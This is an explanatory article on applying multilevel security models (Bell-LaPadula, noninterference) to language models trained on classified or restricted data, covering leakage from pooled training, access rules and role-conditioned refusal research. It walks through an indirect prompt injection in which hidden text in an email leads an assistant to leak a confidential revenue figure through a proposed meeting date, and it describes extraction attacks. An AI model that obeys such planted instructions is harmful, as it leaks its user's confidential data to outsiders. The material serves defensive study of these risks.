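# Multilevel Security in Language Models with Shared Parameters

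## Levels, clearances and the two formal guarantees

Multilevel security is the problem of running one computer system that holds information at several levels of sensitivity when some users are not allowed to read all of it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies were the first to face this problem, when their offices began to share large computers. Organisations that want a single language model for all their staff now face it too.

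Suppose an agency trains one assistant on its own Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret reports. An analyst with a Secret clearance asks it about a shipping company. A Top Secret report ties the company to an arms deal, but nothing at Secret or below does. The assistant describes the company a little more warily than it would have without that report, and names a port that no Secret file connects with the company, though it doesn't quote the report or mention the deal. Without trying to, the analyst has learned something from a report she isn't cleared to read.

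Training combines every report into one set of parameters that all users share, so a trained model contains no separate file that could be withheld the way a clerk withholds a folder in a paper archive. Computer security offers two formal accounts of what protection could mean in such a case, both decades older than language models. The Bell-LaPadula rules restrict which data a process may read and write, and noninterference restricts what a user can observe.

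### Labels and the join

Every report carries a label made up of a level and a set of compartments. In the military scheme that *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) uses as an example, the levels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Compartments mark particular projects or sources. A reader must be admitted to every compartment on the report, so Secret/{A} means "Secret, and only for people admitted to A". A user's clearance is the highest label whose data that user may read.

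Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties*, state the ordering of labels in its standard form. A label with level n₂ and compartments c₂ dominates a label with level n₁ and compartments c₁ exactly when

```
n₁ ≤ n₂   and   c₁ ⊆ c₂
```

Both conditions must hold, so a user with a Top Secret clearance but no compartments cannot open a Secret/{A} report. Secret/{A} and Secret/{B} are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other. With three levels and two compartments, the agency has twelve possible labels. Records with the same label require the same permission, so they form a security domain. A user's access policy is the set of domains open to that user.

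Suppose a clerk summarizes a Secret/{A} report and a Secret/{B} report in one document. The summary needs a label at least as high as both. The lowest such label is Secret/{A,B}, which is called the join of the two. A join combines the highest of the levels with the union of the compartments. Top Secret/{A,B} would also be safe, but it would shut out some people who are allowed to read both reports.

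Denning argued that the label of a combined result has to be this lowest one. If information may pass from a to c, and separately from b to c, a program can copy both to c and combine them there, so a rule against combining them would be ineffective. She also made the label of a result independent of the function that produces it, so anything computed from ten inputs takes the join of all ten labels, even if nine of the inputs hardly affect the answer. This rule is blunt, and it becomes more restrictive as inputs accumulate. For example, a single word count over the agency's whole archive takes the join of every label in the archive.

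### The Bell-LaPadula rules

Bell and LaPadula began work on their model in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), a report for the MITRE Corporation, an American research contractor. Over later reports, the model came to consist of two rules about processes (running programs) and objects (files and anything else that stores data).

- No read up: a process may read an object only if the label of the process dominates the label of the object.
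- No write down: a process may write to an object only if the label of the object dominates the label of the process.

The read rule is the old rule for paper documents. Cristiá and Rossi point out that the write rule has no counterpart on paper and is needed only on a computer. An operating system decides which files a program may open, but not what the program does with the contents once it has read them. An analyst may run a text editor without knowing that its supplier built in a routine that copies Secret files to an Unclassified folder. The write rule blocks the copy whether the program is malicious or merely faulty.

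Together, the rules imply that if information passes from object a through process p to object b, the label of b dominates that of a, because the label of b dominates that of p, which dominates that of a. Denning noted that this argument also covers what she named implicit flows. For example, a process might run the statement "if a = 0 then set b to 0", where b starts as 1. If a is 5, the assignment never runs and no data moves, but anyone who then sees that b is 1 knows that a is not zero. The process had to read a to test it, so the rules already forbid it to write to any b whose label does not dominate that of a.

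In the formal statement of the model that McLean (1987) examined in *Reasoning About Security Models*, each process has a clearance and a current level, which may be lower than the clearance. An analyst with a Secret clearance can therefore write an Unclassified memo by working at the Unclassified level, but she gives up access to Secret files while she does. The model also exempts certain processes, called trusted subjects, from the write rule. This exemption is needed because some programs, such as one that turns a Secret report into a press notice, must read at a high level and write at a lower one. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) thought it needlessly dangerous to admit subsystems that may do anything at all. They wanted each one to have a precise policy that could be verified.

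### System Z

The rules compare labels, so their protection is only as good as the labels. McLean showed this with a deliberately absurd machine called System Z, which starts in a state that satisfies both rules and has one kind of action. Whenever any process asks for any access to any object, the machine lowers every process and object to the lowest level, records the permission in its tables and grants the access. Any process can therefore read any object, yet every state satisfies the rules, because with only one label in use nothing can read up or write down.

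Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem looks as if it should exclude this. Roughly, a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and no step adds or keeps an access that breaks the rules. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed in 1985, the year before he first presented System Z, that the theorem establishes little. McLean reversed the write rule, so that a process could copy secrets into a newspaper, and proved the same theorem for the reversed rule. The proof is by induction over states, and it works for practically any definition of "secure state", good or bad.

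The usual repair is a tranquility principle, under which labels do not change while the system is in use, or at least not in ways that defeat the policy. McLean denied that this principle was part of the original model. One of the rules that Bell and LaPadula supplied for Multics, an operating system of the period, violates it, and McLean thought an absolute ban on label changes too restrictive for practical use. In *Concerning "modeling" of computer security*, Bell (1988) argued that "one recent criticism", very probably McLean's, confused two senses of the word "model" and contained errors of reasoning. He described the model as a tool for thinking about designs before anyone built them. He may well be right about his and LaPadula's aims, but anyone who relies on the rules as a guarantee still needs the extra condition.

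The same fault takes a less absurd form when a process retains what it has read. A process reads a Top Secret file, drops its current level to Secret, and then writes a Secret file. It never holds a forbidden access, but the Secret file may now contain the Top Secret text. McLean could make sense of the write rule only by assuming that a process forgets what it has read when its level changes. An operating system can enforce that by wiping the process's memory. Removing one report from a neural network's parameters is not as simple, and lowering the network's label would not remove anything from them.

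### Noninterference

The Bell-LaPadula rules describe a way of protecting information but do not define what it means for information to be protected. Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* liken this to defining secure encryption by naming one particular algorithm. Goguen and Meseguer defined the goal as noninterference. A group of users G does not interfere with a group H if nothing G does affects what H can see.

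They treated the computer as an automaton. Users issue commands, one function updates the state after each command, and another function gives the output that each user sees. Write w for a sequence of commands from all users, and purge(w) for the same sequence after someone strikes out every command that came from G. Then G does not interfere with H when, for every sequence w and every user u in H,

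```
output to u after w  =  output to u after purge(w)
```

In a multilevel system, the condition must hold at every clearance. For example, deleting every command issued at a label that the Secret analyst's clearance does not dominate must leave her screen unchanged. The definition assumes that restricted information enters the system through commands, so deleting those commands also removes the information.

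A deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same inputs, allows a simpler form. Let h stand for the inputs that a user may not read, l for all the other inputs, including the user's own question, and f(h, l) for what the user observes. The restricted inputs do not interfere with the user when

```
f(h, l) = f(h′, l)    for all l, h and h′
```

The user observes the same thing however the restricted data changes. The Purdue slides give small functions that satisfy or violate this condition. One returns y + y if x is positive and 2·y if not. It branches on x, but x does not interfere with the result because both branches give the same number. Another returns x·y/x, which equals y for every x except zero, where the division fails. A user can tell a failure from a number, so x interferes. A third compares a string the user typed with a stored password. The password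 interferes with the output, as it must for login to work.

The definition of noninterference covers all cases, so one pair of runs that differ refutes it, while pairs that agree prove it only if they cover every case. For the same reason, a monitor that watches a single run cannot enforce noninterference, because the property depends on what would have happened with other data, and a single run contains no trace of that. A monitor can enforce the Bell-LaPadula rules by checking one access at a time.

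Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that their definition covers only the outputs that the output function describes, not other ways users might learn things. It also excludes inference from authorised information. If an analyst can work out what a Top Secret report contains by reading three Secret reports together, noninterference still holds.

### Where the two guarantees differ

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proved that the Bell-LaPadula rules imply noninterference if labels stay fixed and three other conditions hold. What a user sees after an action must depend only on objects that the user may read. When an action changes an object, the new value must depend only on objects that the acting user may read, and that user must have permission to alter the object. Rushby called these three conditions the reference monitor assumptions,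 after the operating system component that checks each access.

Real machines break these conditions quite easily. Take two programs that share one processor. This one runs at Top Secret:

```
repeat:
    read the next bit of a Top Secret file
    if the bit is 1, calculate for one second
    if the bit is 0, sleep for one second
```

The other runs at Secret:

```
repeat once a second:
    note the time on the clock
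    do a short fixed calculation
    write down how long it took
```

The Top Secret program reads at its own level and writes nothing. The Secret program reads an Unclassified clock and writes to a Secret file. Neither program reads up or writes down. But the Secret program's fixed calculation takes longer whenever the Top Secret program is keeping the processor busy, so the list of durations reveals the Top Secret file at one bit per second. At eight bits per character, a page of a thousand characters takes about 2.2 hours.

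In Rushby's terms, what the Secret program observes depends on the processor load, which is not an object with a label. The protection mechanism can have the same weakness. Rushby traced insecure flows in two of Bell and LaPadula's Multics rules to the access tables, which the model also did not treat as objects.

The pair of programs violates noninterference, since changing the Top Secret bit changes what the Secret user observes. But this violation shows up in the analysis only if the description of the system represents the clock readings accurately. If the description assumed that durations never depend on load, noninterference could be proved even though the leak remained. The Purdue slides add that including such details makes the description very complex without making the leak any easier to stop.

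Noninterference can also be more permissive than the Bell-LaPadula rules. It lets a user with a low clearance order the machine to copy one Top Secret file onto another, as long as the user learns nothing about either file. Bell-LaPadula generally forbids this because copying a file involves reading it.

The processor in this example acts as a covert channel, a path that carries information without being designed to. Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973. In 1976, Denning gave a process's effect on system load as her example of a covert channel, but she excluded such channels from her model. Response time is the standard example, but shared memory and error messages can also act as covert channels.

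Declassification is the deliberate, authorised release of information to a lower label. The password check needs it, because even the reply "wrong password" reveals that the password is not the string the user entered. Plain noninterference allows no exceptions. In Rushby's example, Top Secret information may reach a Confidential reader only through a component called a downgrader. Plain noninterference cannot express this policy, because it must either forbid Top Secret users from having any effect on what the Confidential reader sees, which stops the downgrader from releasing anything, or allow such effects, which also permits the direct routes.

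Rushby adopted a repair from Haigh and Young. The comparison of the two runs now removes only the restricted actions with no downgrader action after them. The repaired condition guarantees that all information moving to a lower level passes through the downgrader. It does not guarantee that the downgrader releases the right information, so someone has to specify and check that separately.

### What a language model computes

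Given a sequence x of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(next token | x). The model's parameters, billions of numbers in a large model and often written together as θ, determine this calculation. To produce a response, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

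Training sets the parameters. The usual measure of error on a passage, the loss L, adds up −log p for each token that actually came next, so it is large where the model gave the real text a low probability. A gradient step then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

```
θ  ←  θ − η ∇L(θ)
```

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient, which has one entry for each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. One step on one report can shift every parameter, and the next step, on a different report, starts from the shifted values. Developers first train a base model on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more specialized body of text, such as an agency's reports.

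Fine-tuning need not touch the base model. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that developers train while the original ones stay frozen. In the common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix W of the base model gives way to

```
W + BA
```

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. When W is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 8, W has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Gradient steps change only A and B, so removing the product BA restores the base model exactly, and whatever the adapter learned from its training data is stored only in A and B.

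Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and places them in the input x ahead of the question. A passage influences the response because the model computes its probabilities from x, and the influence ends when the passage is removed from the input. Each stored document can keep its label, and the software can compare that label with the user's clearance before fetching any passage from the document.

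In all of these arrangements, the model's output is a distribution and the response is a random draw from it, so the same question can get different answers even if the data hasn't changed. The formula f(h, l) = f(h′, l) therefore has to become a statement about probabilities. The Purdue slides describe noninterference for randomised programs as harder to define and leave it out. They do cover nondeducibility, a weaker notion that requires only that no observation ever lets the user rule out a possible value of the restricted data. In their counterexample, a low user can request the nth letter of a restricted file, and the system returns the true letter with 99.9 per cent probability and a random one otherwise. The system satisfies nondeducibility because no answer rules anything out, yet the user can read the file. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability.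 If software samples from the full distribution, the model would satisfy nondeducibility even if it reproduced a Top Secret report almost word for word.

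## What happens when one model is trained on data of several levels

Suppose the agency fine-tunes one model on every report it holds. In Bell-LaPadula terms, training is a process that reads the reports and writes one object, the weights file, which stores the parameters θ. The two rules determine this file's label.

### The label of a weights file

The training process reads every report, so its label must dominate the label of every report. It then writes the weights file, so the file's label must dominate the process's label. The lowest label that meets both conditions is the join of all the labels in the training data. Weights trained on Secret/{A} and Secret/{B} reports therefore carry the label Secret/{A,B}.

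The same rules apply when the model runs. The process that serves the model has to read the weights, so it runs at Secret/{A,B} or higher and may write only to objects whose labels dominate its own. The screen of an analyst cleared for Secret/{A} is labeled Secret/{A}, which doesn't dominate Secret/{A,B}, so the process can't write to it. The analyst therefore can't use the model, even to ask about A reports she may open in the archive.

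| Training data | Label of the weights | Open to an analyst cleared for Secret/{A}? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified reports | Unclassified | Yes |
| Unclassified and Secret/{A} reports | Secret/{A} | Yes |
| Secret/{A} and Secret/{B} reports | Secret/{A,B} | No |
| A million Unclassified reports and one Top Secret report | Top Secret | No |

Training on the data in order of classification can reduce this problem a little, because developers routinely save copies of the weights during training. If the agency trains first on its Unclassified reports, then on Secret ones and then on Top Secret ones, the copy saved at the end of each stage needs only the join of the labels on the reports used so far. One training run then produces three models, one for each level of clearance.

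When data is divided into compartments, a single training sequence can't produce a model for every clearance. If the agency trains a model on A reports before B reports, it can save a copy for people admitted to A, but not one for people admitted only to B. For them, it needs a second run that branches off before the A reports. With three levels and two compartments, the agency needs up to twelve models to give people at every clearance a model trained on all the data they may see. Each further compartment doubles the number, so ten compartments would require up to 3,072 models.

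### Noninterference for a trained model

The Bell-LaPadula rules deny the analyst access to the model even if its answers to her don't depend on any B report. Noninterference concerns only what she observes, so one system could in principle serve everybody. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the definition of noninterference to trained models.

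They divide the training set D into security domains d₁ to d_m, and the system receives the user's access policy a along with each query x. Write M_D(a, x) for the resulting distribution over all possible outputs when the training set was D. The system satisfies noninterference for that policy if, for any two training sets D and D′ that agree on every domain in a,

```
M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)    for every query x
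```

This is the earlier condition f(h, l) = f(h′, l), with the inaccessible domains as h and everything else as l. The equality covers the whole distribution, so restricted data may not make any response even slightly more or less likely. Nondeducibility does not rule out such changes in probability. Tiwari and colleagues also made the definition termination-sensitive, so restricted data may not affect where a response ends either.

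D′ can contain anything in the inaccessible domains, including nothing. The analyst must therefore get exactly the same distribution of answers as she would from a system trained with those domains empty, so restricted reports can neither improve nor worsen her answers.

Training uses random numbers, for example to order the documents. Two runs on identical data can therefore produce different models, which breaks the equality even when no secret is involved. The natural remedy is to hold the random numbers fixed and change only the data. Averaging over the random numbers separately for each query would be too weak. Suppose training draws a random bit r, and the model answers one question with r. It answers a second question with r if a restricted bit is 0, and with the opposite of r if the restricted bit is 1. Each answer alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the restricted bit is,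 but comparing the two reveals it.

### Why pooled training fails

Take one gradient step on a batch that mixes reports the analyst may read with reports she may not. The gradient of the total loss is the sum of two gradients:

```
θ_new = θ − η (g_low + g_high)
```

Replacing the restricted reports with different ones, whose gradient is g′_high, changes the updated parameters by η(g_high − g′_high), which is zero only if both sets of reports have the same gradient. At the next step, the training software computes the gradient of the low reports from these changed parameters, which changes that gradient too. After the first step, the contribution of the low reports depends on the restricted reports, so nobody can simply subtract the restricted contribution at the end.

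Different parameters don't have to mean different answers, so consider a model small enough to follow all the way. It has one parameter p, the probability that "north" is the next word after "The convoy turned". Ten low reports contain the phrase, and six of them continue with "north". Ten restricted reports contain it too, and either none or all of those continue with "north". If k out of n reports say "north", the loss is

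```
L(p) = −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)
```

and it is lowest at p = k/n. Training therefore leads to these values:

| Restricted reports that say "north" | p after pooled training | p after training on low reports only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 6/20 = 0.3 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| 10 of 10 | 16/20 = 0.8 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

A low user can open the ten low reports and count six that say "north". If she knows there are ten restricted reports, she can calculate 20p − 6 to get the number of those that say "north". This works for any number from 0 to 10, because each restricted report that says "north" adds 0.05 to p.

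Showing her only words instead of the probability doesn't help much, because she can ask the same question ten times and guess that the restricted reports say "north" if at least six answers do. In either case, she is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. To satisfy noninterference, the system would have to use p = 0.6 for her in both cases, though it could still use 0.3 or 0.8 for a user who may read all twenty reports.

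A large training set can dilute the influence of restricted reports but does not remove it. Among a million low reports that all contain the phrase, a single restricted one moves p by about a millionth, and a user would need hundreds of billions of answers to detect the change. Noninterference still fails, but the model might satisfy a guarantee that allows a small measured influence, such as differential privacy.

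Dilution works only if many low reports bear on the same question. In the example of the shipping company, no Secret file connects the company with the port, so in a counting model the one Top Secret report would set the probability of that port to 1. Reports often have high labels because they contain facts that lower reports lack, so dilution is weakest for the facts that most need protection. In a real network, unlike a counting model, the same parameters are used for many phrases. This can blur a single fact, but it also lets a report on one ship change the answers about others.

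### Leaks from models in use

The counting example proves that pooled training can leak data, but it doesn't show how much a large model leaks in practice. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the evidence on leakage from models that companies fine-tune on internal documents. They cite studies from 2021 to 2024 on two kinds of attack. In an extraction attack, an attacker questions a model until it reproduces text from its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Revealing membership alone could harm an intelligence agency, because the existence of a report on a company shows that the agency was interested in it.

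Bhatt and colleagues cite studies reporting that memorization grows with the size of the model and of the training set. They add that a model can leak information without copying text. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its personnel files, including its pay policies, and then let all staff use it. An employee outside the personnel department may learn the policies in paraphrase, perhaps without trying to. This example is hypothetical, and they don't measure how often such leaks happen. Paraphrase is also harder to measure than copying, since a search for matching strings would miss it.

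Bhatt and colleagues then review the usual defences. Some companies remove duplicates and personal details from the data before training. This makes the model less likely to memorize particular items but guarantees nothing, and a scrubbing tool wouldn't recognise a pay policy as a personal detail. Other companies scan the model's outputs with data loss prevention software, which looks for patterns such as financial or health data. Such software can't detect whether an answer to Bob derives from documents he may not read. Like any monitor that watches a single run, it cannot enforce noninterference. Developers can also discourage memorization during training, but Bhatt and colleagues argue that doing so strongly enough to hide a whole body of documents would ruin the model for the people entitled to use it.

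An organisation could avoid all this by keeping restricted documents out of training and relying on retrieval. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* describes American defence contractors who do this, so that analysts retrieve only the data their jobs permit. Tiwari and colleagues accept that existing access controls can largely handle retrieval, but they don't think retrieval replaces training. Retrieved passages lengthen the input and make every answer more expensive, which limits how much new information the model can take in this way. They also expect fine-tuning to work better for teaching a model an organisation's terminology and style, or for drawing on a large body of documents at once. Some of this reasoning reflects the models of the time and would weaken if long inputs became cheaper, though the argument about terminology and style depends less on cost.

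### Restricting the model to people who may read all its data

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that only a strict access check can prevent the leak. Under their rule, an organisation that fine-tunes a public model on sensitive documents may give the resulting model only to users who are allowed to read every one of those documents. This is the join rule applied to documents that each have a list of permitted readers instead of a level and compartments.

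The rule trivially achieves noninterference. A user who passes the check may read every domain, so any two training sets that agree on everything she may read are identical. A user who fails sees no output.

The difficulty is deciding which model to build. Suppose a company has 170 documents:

| Documents | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| 40 company notices | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| 100 project files | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
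| 30 personnel files | Ana, Dev |

A model for all four people can use only the 40 notices. A model for Ana, Ben and Chloe can use 140 documents, and one for Ana and Dev can use 70. Bhatt and colleagues call each option a biclique, a term from graph theory for two sets in which every member of one is linked to every member of the other. Here the links are permissions to read. They score each option by multiplying the number of readers by the number of documents, which gives 160, 420 and 140. The company would build the second model, so Dev would have only the public one, and no model would use the personnel files.

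Finding the highest-scoring biclique is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Their shortcut starts from the reader lists that already exist. For each distinct list, it does the following:

1. Collect every document that everyone on the list may read.
2. Add any other person who may read all of those documents.
3. Discard the result if it has too few people or too few documents.

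It then keeps the result with the highest score. The shortcut finds the true maximum if the best group of readers matches one of the existing lists, which Bhatt and colleagues think is likely in companies where a few lists govern most documents. But the score treats all documents as equally useful, so a thousand canteen menus would score higher than a hundred engineering reports with the same readers. Bhatt and colleagues suggest weighting documents and users by importance as future work.

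The method is practical enough that Microsoft, where they work, has put a first version of it into Copilot Tuning, a product that large customers use to fine-tune models on their own documents. But they publish no figures on how many documents or employees the resulting models cover, so it's hard to say how much the customers give up.

Tiwari and colleagues compared GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a version fine-tuned on additional text, using 50 Reddit forums as stand-ins for security domains. The fine-tuned version had lower perplexity throughout. This is evidence that leaving out domain data can hurt performance, though the loss might be smaller for a current model trained on far more text.

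A company could instead fine-tune a separate model for each access policy, so that each user benefits from all the data they may read. Tiwari and colleagues point out that m domains allow up to 2^m policies, so ten domains could need 1,024 models and thirty could need more than a billion. The number of models the agency needs grows in the same way with compartments but not with levels, because anyone cleared for a level may also read the levels below it. Tiwari and colleagues propose training one small module, such as an adapter, for each domain and combining only the modules that a user's policy permits.

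Permissions also change. The company can revoke Ana's access to a project file in seconds by removing her name from the file's list. Under the rule, she must then lose access to the whole model, unless the company retrains it without that file. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing permissions and lists that are wrong to begin with as problems for later work.

### When the reader is not the person asking

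People other than the user sometimes read a model's answer. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts Alice's emails. The model in this example is public and has no restricted training data, and information leaks through retrieval.

Bob, who can't read Alice's mailbox, sends her a message asking for a meeting. He hides an instruction in the message, for example in white text on a white background, to look up the revenue of Project X in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, the software searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and places this in the model's input. The draft proposes 7 May. The date looks harmless to Alice, so she sends the reply, and Bob learns the revenue from the date.

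Alice had permission to read everything the assistant retrieved, so checking only her permissions would not reveal the violation. In Bell-LaPadula terms, the violation is a write down, because a process that has read Alice's confidential mail writes to Bob, who isn't allowed to read it. A filter that searches the draft for revenue figures would miss the leak, since the draft contains only a date. Bhatt and colleagues present the attack as a worked demonstration and don't report how often it succeeds against actual products.

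They therefore extend their rule to every participant in an exchange. When Alice writes to Bob, the assistant may retrieve only documents that both may read, and it may use a fine-tuned model only if both may read all of its training data. If Bob works for another company, the system will usually have to use a public model. Alice may consent to the use of a document that Bob can't read, which amounts to declassification. She has to approve the use of the document itself, not just the finished draft, because she also approves the draft in the attack.

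### Plans to train on classified data

The United States military has so far mostly used models that others trained. In May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy models on its classified networks (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). By September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026), the Pentagon was using commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems, with different suppliers and security levels for different workspaces. Deploying a model this way need not put classified information into its weights, because the model can be given classified documents through retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged.

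The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays a report by MIT Technology Review, which cites an American defence official. Under the plan, companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train military versions of their models on classified material that could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. They would train a copy of their model in data centres accredited for classified projects. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using classified data, officials want to test how well the models perform with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

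These arrangements cover where the copy is kept and which outsiders may access it. The Decoder's account doesn't mention what label the trained copy would carry or which members of the military could query it.

Existing rules give only indirect guidance. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint advice from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners, addressed to owners of national security systems among others. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the advice includes classifying an AI system's inputs and outputs at the same level. Whether this prevents leaks between levels depends on what counts as an input. If the training data counts as an input and the weights as an output, the weights take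 the level of the data. If only the user's question counts, a model with Top Secret weights would answer a Secret question with text marked Secret, even if that text revealed Top Secret information.

A rule for American contractors in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, is closer to the join. It requires an email sent on a classified system to carry the highest classification of its attachments, even if the message contains nothing classified. Applying this rule to weights is an analogy, and the recipient of an email can at least separate the attachment from the message. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI*, a vendor's page, applies the principle directly to models and says that a model trained on sensitive data inherits the classification of that data. It also warns that someone who obtains the parameters can analyse them to reconstruct training data. The claim about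 classification is a commercial opinion, not an official rule, but it agrees with the Bell-LaPadula rules.

On that reading, a trained copy should carry the join of its training labels, stay on a network accredited for that label, and answer only people whose clearances dominate it. Separate networks for each level would enforce part of this, because a user without a Top Secret clearance can't log in to a Top Secret network. But they wouldn't enforce compartments. Everyone on a Secret network has a Secret clearance, but few are likely to belong to every compartment whose reports the network stores. If the Pentagon trained one model on all of those reports, it would have to deny most of the network's users access to the model or accept that the model might reveal one compartment's reports to members of another. It could leave out the compartmented reports, but those may well be the reason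 it wanted to train on classified data.

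## Training one model to recognise who is asking

Under the join rule, an organisation that trains one model on all its data must deny most of its staff access to that model. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by keeping the restricted knowledge available to the model on every request and adding a learned component that withholds it from users without the required clearance. An analyst with a Secret clearance would then use the same weights as a colleague with a Top Secret clearance, and the system would signal to the model which of them was asking.

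### Refusals that depend on the user's role

The simplest signal is a line of text in the model's input that states the user's role or permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models act on such text when people ask questions about databases. The model received a question in English, a list of the database's tables and columns, and the user's permissions. It had to either write a query in SQL, the standard database language, or reply "Access Denied". The permissions named particular tables and columns, so an ordinary program could determine whether the model should answer or refuse each question. Each of the 233 databases had four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables.

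They compared three designs:

- One prompt asks a model to check the permissions and write the query.
- One model writes the query without seeing the permissions, and a second model then checks the query against them.
- LoRA fine-tuning on correct decisions trains a model to refuse without a second check.

The table shows how many forbidden requests each design let through on Spider, the simpler of the two database collections that Klisura and colleagues used. The figures are calculated from the recall they report. The prompts for the first two designs contained no worked examples.

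| Model | One prompt | Two steps | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.2% | 13.8% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 8.1% | 13.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9% | 15.8% | 7.1% |

The second check helped three of the four models. DeepSeek-R1 let more forbidden requests through with it, but the share of its refusals that were wrong fell from 24.1 to 10.2 per cent. The fine-tuned Mistral did best overall, with 6.4 per cent of its refusals wrong. Its fine-tuning had not covered BIRD, a collection with larger databases and longer policies. On BIRD it let through 19.3 per cent of forbidden requests and 43.8 per cent of its refusals were wrong, so much of what it had learned seems to have been specific to Spider.

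Long policies also hurt the two-step design. On the longest policies in BIRD, it refused 97.4 per cent of forbidden requests, but nearly half of the requests it refused should have been allowed. Klisura and colleagues also report a leakage rate of 33 per cent for these policies. They define leakage as forbidden requests that the system permits, so the 97.4 and 33 per cent figures can't both be right. Smaller models occasionally replied "Access Denied" and then wrote the query anyway.

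In this experiment, the model never holds the restricted data. If it wrongly permits a request, it produces a query, which the database can still reject. Klisura and colleagues justify the model's refusals partly by efficiency, because checking permissions first reduces work on queries the database would reject. In their simulation of 2,000 requests, checking first cut the number of calls to the model from 5,168 to 2,734. When the restricted knowledge is in the model's weights, wrongly permitting a request discloses the answer itself, and no database can block it.

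In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) came closer to that case by training models on the answers as well as the permissions. They invented two organisations, each with 20 roles. In one, a chief executive supervises 19 people directly, and the other has four departments with managers. For each question and answer, they found the lowest role entitled to the answer and made four training examples, two from entitled roles and two from roles that should be refused, including one that did not exist in the organisation. A prefix such as "Position: 1.2" gave the role.

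They put the decision in three different places. A small classifier can read the question and role and output "allow" or "deny" before any language model answers. A language model can be fine-tuned to do the same job. Or a language model can learn to answer or refuse directly, with no separate decision. These are the results for the most accurate model of each kind, on questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers:

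| Design | Forbidden requests granted | Permitted requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (ModernBERT Large) | 18.9% | 4.7% |
| Language model as classifier (Llama 3.2 3B) | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Language model that answers or refuses (Llama 3.2 3B) | 26.7% | 16.7% |

The same language model made more errors of both kinds when it had to answer questions and enforce permissions at the same time. On a second set of questions, which GPT-4.1 mini wrote to resemble office work, the small classifiers granted between 27.9 and 77.1 per cent of forbidden requests. All these models are small by current standards, and larger ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but even the best result here would be unacceptable for Top Secret reports.

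### A signal in the wording of the question

A user might imitate a line of text that states a role. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, put the signal into the choice of words instead. Their system has two groups of users, trusted experts and laypeople, and it works as follows:

1. The system checks the user's login.
2. A small language model rewrites the question. Its vocabulary has a common part, which covers the 500 most frequent words, and the rest is split at random into two halves, one for each group.
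3. For an expert, the software subtracts 10 from the score of every token in the laypeople's half. This makes such a token about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. For a layperson it does the reverse.
4. A larger model, fine-tuned to answer questions in the experts' wording and refuse restricted ones in the laypeople's, receives only the rewritten question.

Ordinary software checks the login, but whether an answer is withheld depends on whether the fine-tuned model detects a slight bias in vocabulary. Saha and colleagues used medical and legal questions as stand-ins for dangerous topics. The larger model was GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini.

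For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the original questions. This worked almost perfectly on questions like those in the training data but failed on others. On medical exam questions of a kind it had not trained on, the ordinary fine-tuned GPT-4o refused laypeople 1 per cent of the time, whereas with the biased wording it refused them every time. It also wrongly refused experts on 5.4 per cent of those questions and on 15.2 per cent of the questions in a legal collection.

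Saha and colleagues say that the method "fails-closed", meaning that it errs towards refusal. The GPT-4o results support this, but GPT-4.1-mini answered 36.2 per cent of the medical exam questions from laypeople that it should have refused. The experiment also restricted topics rather than records, so it did not test laypeople trying to learn what a particular confidential document contained.

### Steering the activations

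A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, the model represents every token as a vector of a few thousand numbers, called its activation. Two methods from overlapping teams at the University of Science and Technology of China change these vectors while the model is running. Both rely on the observation that the same question produces visibly different activations when it comes with different permissions.

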